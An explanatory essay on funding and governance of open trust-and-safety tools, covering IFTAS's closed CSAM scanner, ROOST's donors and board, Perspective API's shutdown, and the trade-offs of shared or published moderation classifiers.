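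IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) describes a pilot with eight services that had about 30,000 monthly active users in total. In 26 weeks, the pilot received 1.86 million files, and IFTAS sent NCMEC 53 reports about 80 of them. All 80 showed real victims, and none was AI-generated. IFTAS did not report some other matches because its reviewers lacked the expertise to classify them.

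The technology alone cost more than $60,000 a year, according to IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*. Eight services sharing that cost would pay about $7,500 each, and 800 would pay about $75 each if the total stayed the same, though more traffic would presumably raise it. Legal advice and review cost much more, and IFTAS's planned budget with the scanner was $1.2 million.

IFTAS asked dozens of foundations and hundreds of companies and other organisations for funding, but in 2024 this raised just under $10,000, mostly from small donors. Foundations called the work vital but "not aligned with our current funding goals". The communities couldn't easily have paid either. In IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), the communities that disclosed their finances together raised $13,933 a month but had fixed costs of $21,402.

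In March 2025, IFTAS (2025) announced the end of the scanner and several other services. One of them, FediCheck, helped server owners block harmful domains, and IFTAS published its code so that others could run it. The scanner's code also survived, but IFTAS's *Real Change from Real Answers* (2025) described it that August as "currently unfunded to run". Volunteers who couldn't pay for servers, lawyers and reviewers still couldn't run the scanner themselves.

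IFTAS pointed its users to a free scanning service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and later to the Internet Watch Foundation's Image Intercept. There seems to be no record of how many of the eight switched. In the 2025 survey of 184 services, moderators and administrators still ranked CSAM detection second among the tools they needed, after spam detection, so the replacements hadn't met the demand.

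Cutting services didn't secure the rest of the organisation for long. IFTAS's *Staying the Course* called the reduced programme "fully funded for a year at least", but by January 2026 the nonprofit described itself as critically underfunded, with its only full-time worker unpaid.

### Who funds ROOST, and who runs it?

ROOST started with far more money. Platformer put its launch funding at $27 million, while François, ROOST's president, gave $28 million in *Launching ROOST*. The difference may only be rounding, since The Manila Times (2025) reported "more than $27 million" for the first four years. That is about $7 million a year, and it would run out in early 2029 if ROOST spent it evenly and raised nothing more.

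The corporate founding partners are Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, a games company. The others are philanthropies, including the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and organisations linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The launch announcements don't break the total down by donor, so it is hard to tell how serious it would be to lose one.

François stresses that ROOST isn't a corporate membership organisation, so companies don't get a vote by paying dues. But some donors' employees help to run it. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists ten board members, including Discord's Clint Smith, who co-chairs the board, and Google's Vincent Courson. The eight-member technical committee includes one employee each from Roblox, Discord and OpenAI, and the Roblox employee co-chairs it. Donor companies therefore have less formal control than GIFCT's founders had when they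 held every board seat, but they have a substantial say in what ROOST builds.

ROOST's *Project Roles* sets out two limits on this influence. A company that employs one of a project's maintainers doesn't itself become the maintainer. Anyone can also copy the code and develop it separately, which ROOST calls "a very real check" on its own control. This option helps a three-person company much less than it helps Discord, which has engineers who could maintain a copy. *Project Roles* has no conflict-of-interest rule, such as one requiring OpenAI's committee member to step aside when the committee discusses OpenAI's products, although ROOST may have one elsewhere.

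What happened to IFTAS is the best argument for taking corporate money. It was willing to accept money from fewer and fewer companies, foundations turned it down, and its most valuable service closed. Corporate donors can also contribute code and experienced staff, which foundations usually can't.

The main argument against relying on donations is that donors decide what to give. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025), which covers ROOST's first year, acknowledged that some of the most urgently needed open components, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. Coop now connects to free classifiers for new abuse images, but Google and OpenAI host them. If they stop, a company using Coop can keep the review software but not the classifiers.

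Donors may also favour tools that suit large services. In the IFTAS survey, 47% of respondents hosted fewer than 100 accounts, and IFTAS found that moderation tools increasingly suited much bigger communities. It warned of "commercial capture", in which a few corporate-backed services become the only practical way to moderate. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Khan, 2025) suggests training, grants and technical support for groups that can't adapt the tools themselves. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses that the Knight Foundation funds both it and ROOST.

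Governments could pay for some of this. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund awarded Mastodon, the best-known fediverse software project, €614,000 to improve its software and the wider network. According to Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026), €90,000 of this is for other projects that adopt the resulting protocols. Public money would reduce dependence on technology companies, but this award is only about a tenth of what ROOST can spend in a year. It is also a one-off agreement, so it doesn't pay for permanent maintenance.

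For small deployers, corporate funding still looks much better than no funding, particularly when they can keep the product after the donor leaves.

### When the owner switches the service off

Users of Perspective API, a free service that Google subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017, can't keep using it. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score for toxicity, roughly how rude or disruptive the comment is. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the New York Times.

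Jigsaw's Perspective API will stop on 31 December 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for such a specialised tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to another. Jigsaw has at least given users months of notice, which Smyte's customers did not get.

Some forum owners are moving to general-purpose language models. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes discussion software, owners talked about disabling the Perspective plugin, and others recommended a language model combined with automatic rules. One owner had no other toxicity tool and planned to think about it later. These few posts don't show what most users did.

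Without Perspective, researchers have lost a filter and can no longer repeat old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. People can use this archive to compare a new classifier with the old scores, but not to score new comments.

A hosted service can also change while it is running. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users a fixed version to stay on. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A forum owner who kept the same threshold through such a change might have mistaken a drop in flagged posts for an improvement in users' behaviour.

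| | Software a deployer can copy | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| If the owner stops supporting it | The copy keeps working, but nobody may update it | It stops working |
| If the owner changes it | The deployer can keep the old version | The change may reach everyone without notice |
| Who runs it | The deployer | The owner |
| Examples | Coop, Osprey, downloadable guard models | Perspective, OpenAI's CSAM classifier |

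A downloaded classifier also gets worse over time, because people invent new slurs and image models produce new styles. A company with no engineer might do better with a hosted service for five years than with a downloaded classifier that nobody updates. Before relying on the hosted service, the company could choose a replacement and save a few hundred of its own past decisions to test the replacement on.

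### What if 100 services use one classifier?

Suppose a fraudster sends the same 1,000 scam messages through 100 services, each using a classifier that catches 90% of scam messages. The table compares one shared classifier with 100 different ones whose errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely.

| | One shared classifier | 100 independent classifiers |
|---|---|---|
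| Messages that get past all 100 services | 100 | Practically none |
| Messages that get past at least one service | 100 | Practically all 1,000 |
| Deliveries, out of 100,000 attempts | 10,000 | About 10,000 |

If 100 services use independent classifiers, the chance that a given message gets past all of them is 0.1¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Each message gets through at about ten services, whereas with a shared classifier a few messages get through at all 100. The total number of deliveries is the same in both cases.

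Independent filters therefore make it harder for someone to get through to every service, but easier for someone who needs only one. A user who wants a fake nude of a classmate can try one image app after another. If 100 apps have independent filters that each miss 10% of such requests, the chance that at least one app accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 99.997%. If the apps share one filter and the user sends the same request each time, the chance is 10%.

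Different classifiers are more clearly useful when one picture has to pass several checks. Suppose an image app and the social network where the user posts the result each miss 10% of abusive pictures. If their classifiers' errors were independent, 1% would get past both, compared with 10% if the two companies used the same classifier.

Classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes. A blurred picture or an unfamiliar code word is hard for any of them to classify. Developers also reuse one another's data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. A forum that switches from Perspective to Detoxify may keep many of the same errors. Few organisations can lawfully supply abuse images for training, so separate developers may well end up with similar collections.

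If two classifiers each miss 100 of 1,000 abusive pictures and their errors are independent, about 10 pictures will get past both. If half of the pictures that one misses also get past the other, 50 will get past both. Adding the second classifier would then still halve the number of misses, but independent errors would have cut it by 90%.

Perspective's errors spread even to systems that didn't use it directly. Researchers used its scores to label training data for other models and judged those models by how well they agreed with Perspective, so a model could score well even if it had copied Perspective's mistakes. Some of the mistakes were large. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a site that used one threshold for both languages would probably have let the Hindi insult through.

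Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. In a 2021 mathematical study of hiring, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers who all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each employer alone. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in 2022 that systems trained on shared data more often failed the same people.

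Something similar could happen with abuse tools. OpenAI's classifier misses more abuse images tagged as showing Black people than images of other groups, so if every small app relied on it, the same children would be less protected on all of them. If it wrongly flagged a parent's harmless beach photo, every app could refuse the photo.

### Fixing a shared tool once

If OpenAI closed that gap, every app that sends it pictures could benefit at once, whereas 100 small companies with their own classifiers would each have to find and fix the problem separately, and most have nobody to do it.

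Outsiders also learn more about a widely used tool. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented, partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that nobody has comparable evidence about its closed competitors. A small company's own classifier could have worse biases that no one ever measures.

However, shared code only gets fixed if somebody maintains it. Khan gives the example of log4j, a free component for recording what software does. A few developers maintained it, and a serious flaw in it affected products across the industry. Users of downloaded software must also install the fix, and a founder who set up a guard model two years ago may not know that a fix exists.

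A small deployer is usually better off sharing a good classifier than using a poor one of its own. If the shared one misses 10% of abuse and the private one misses 40%, making different errors from other deployers does little to offset the extra misses. The deployer can then add a check that works differently, such as a hash list beside an image classifier. For text, it could also add a second classifier, since Ponak and colleagues describe a proliferation of open safety models. But two classifiers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages could together flag nearly 2%, almost doubling the number of harmless messages to review.

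### Does publishing a filter help abusers more than defenders?

Publishing a filter helps abusers because they can download it and test it privately as many times as they like. If the filter is hosted instead, its owner can notice repeated attempts and suspend the account.

Releasing a filter openly also helps defenders, who can test it on their own users' languages, retrain it and warn others about its weaknesses. Platformer compares this with computer security in the 1990s, when companies began sharing open security tools. Attackers could read the code too, but more people found and repaired the flaws. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, while retraining a classifier may fix some errors and introduce others.

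Keeping a filter closed also hides less than it seems to. Researchers found Perspective's biases without having the model, and Hartmann and colleagues say newer methods make such outside audits practical with fewer queries. A patient abuser can also learn from a live service's refusals.

Nobody seems to have measured whether publishing safety tools helps defenders or abusers more, and it probably depends on the tool. Publishing review software like Coop gives abusers very little, because people mainly use it to make and record decisions. A company can also use Osprey's public code and keep its own rules private. Publishing text classifiers probably helps defenders more, since many people can lawfully test and improve them, including speakers of languages the developer neglected.

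The case for publishing a CSAM image classifier is much weaker. Few defenders could lawfully collect the images needed to test or retrain it, and offenders could study it in private. Restricting access seems right, but small deployers could then lose access if the provider shuts the classifier down, as Perspective's users now face.

A developer could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to give the classifier to an organisation such as NCMEC if it stops supporting it. Meta did something similar with a less sensitive product in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it. The recipient would also need money to run the classifier, so the developer would have to provide some along with the model.
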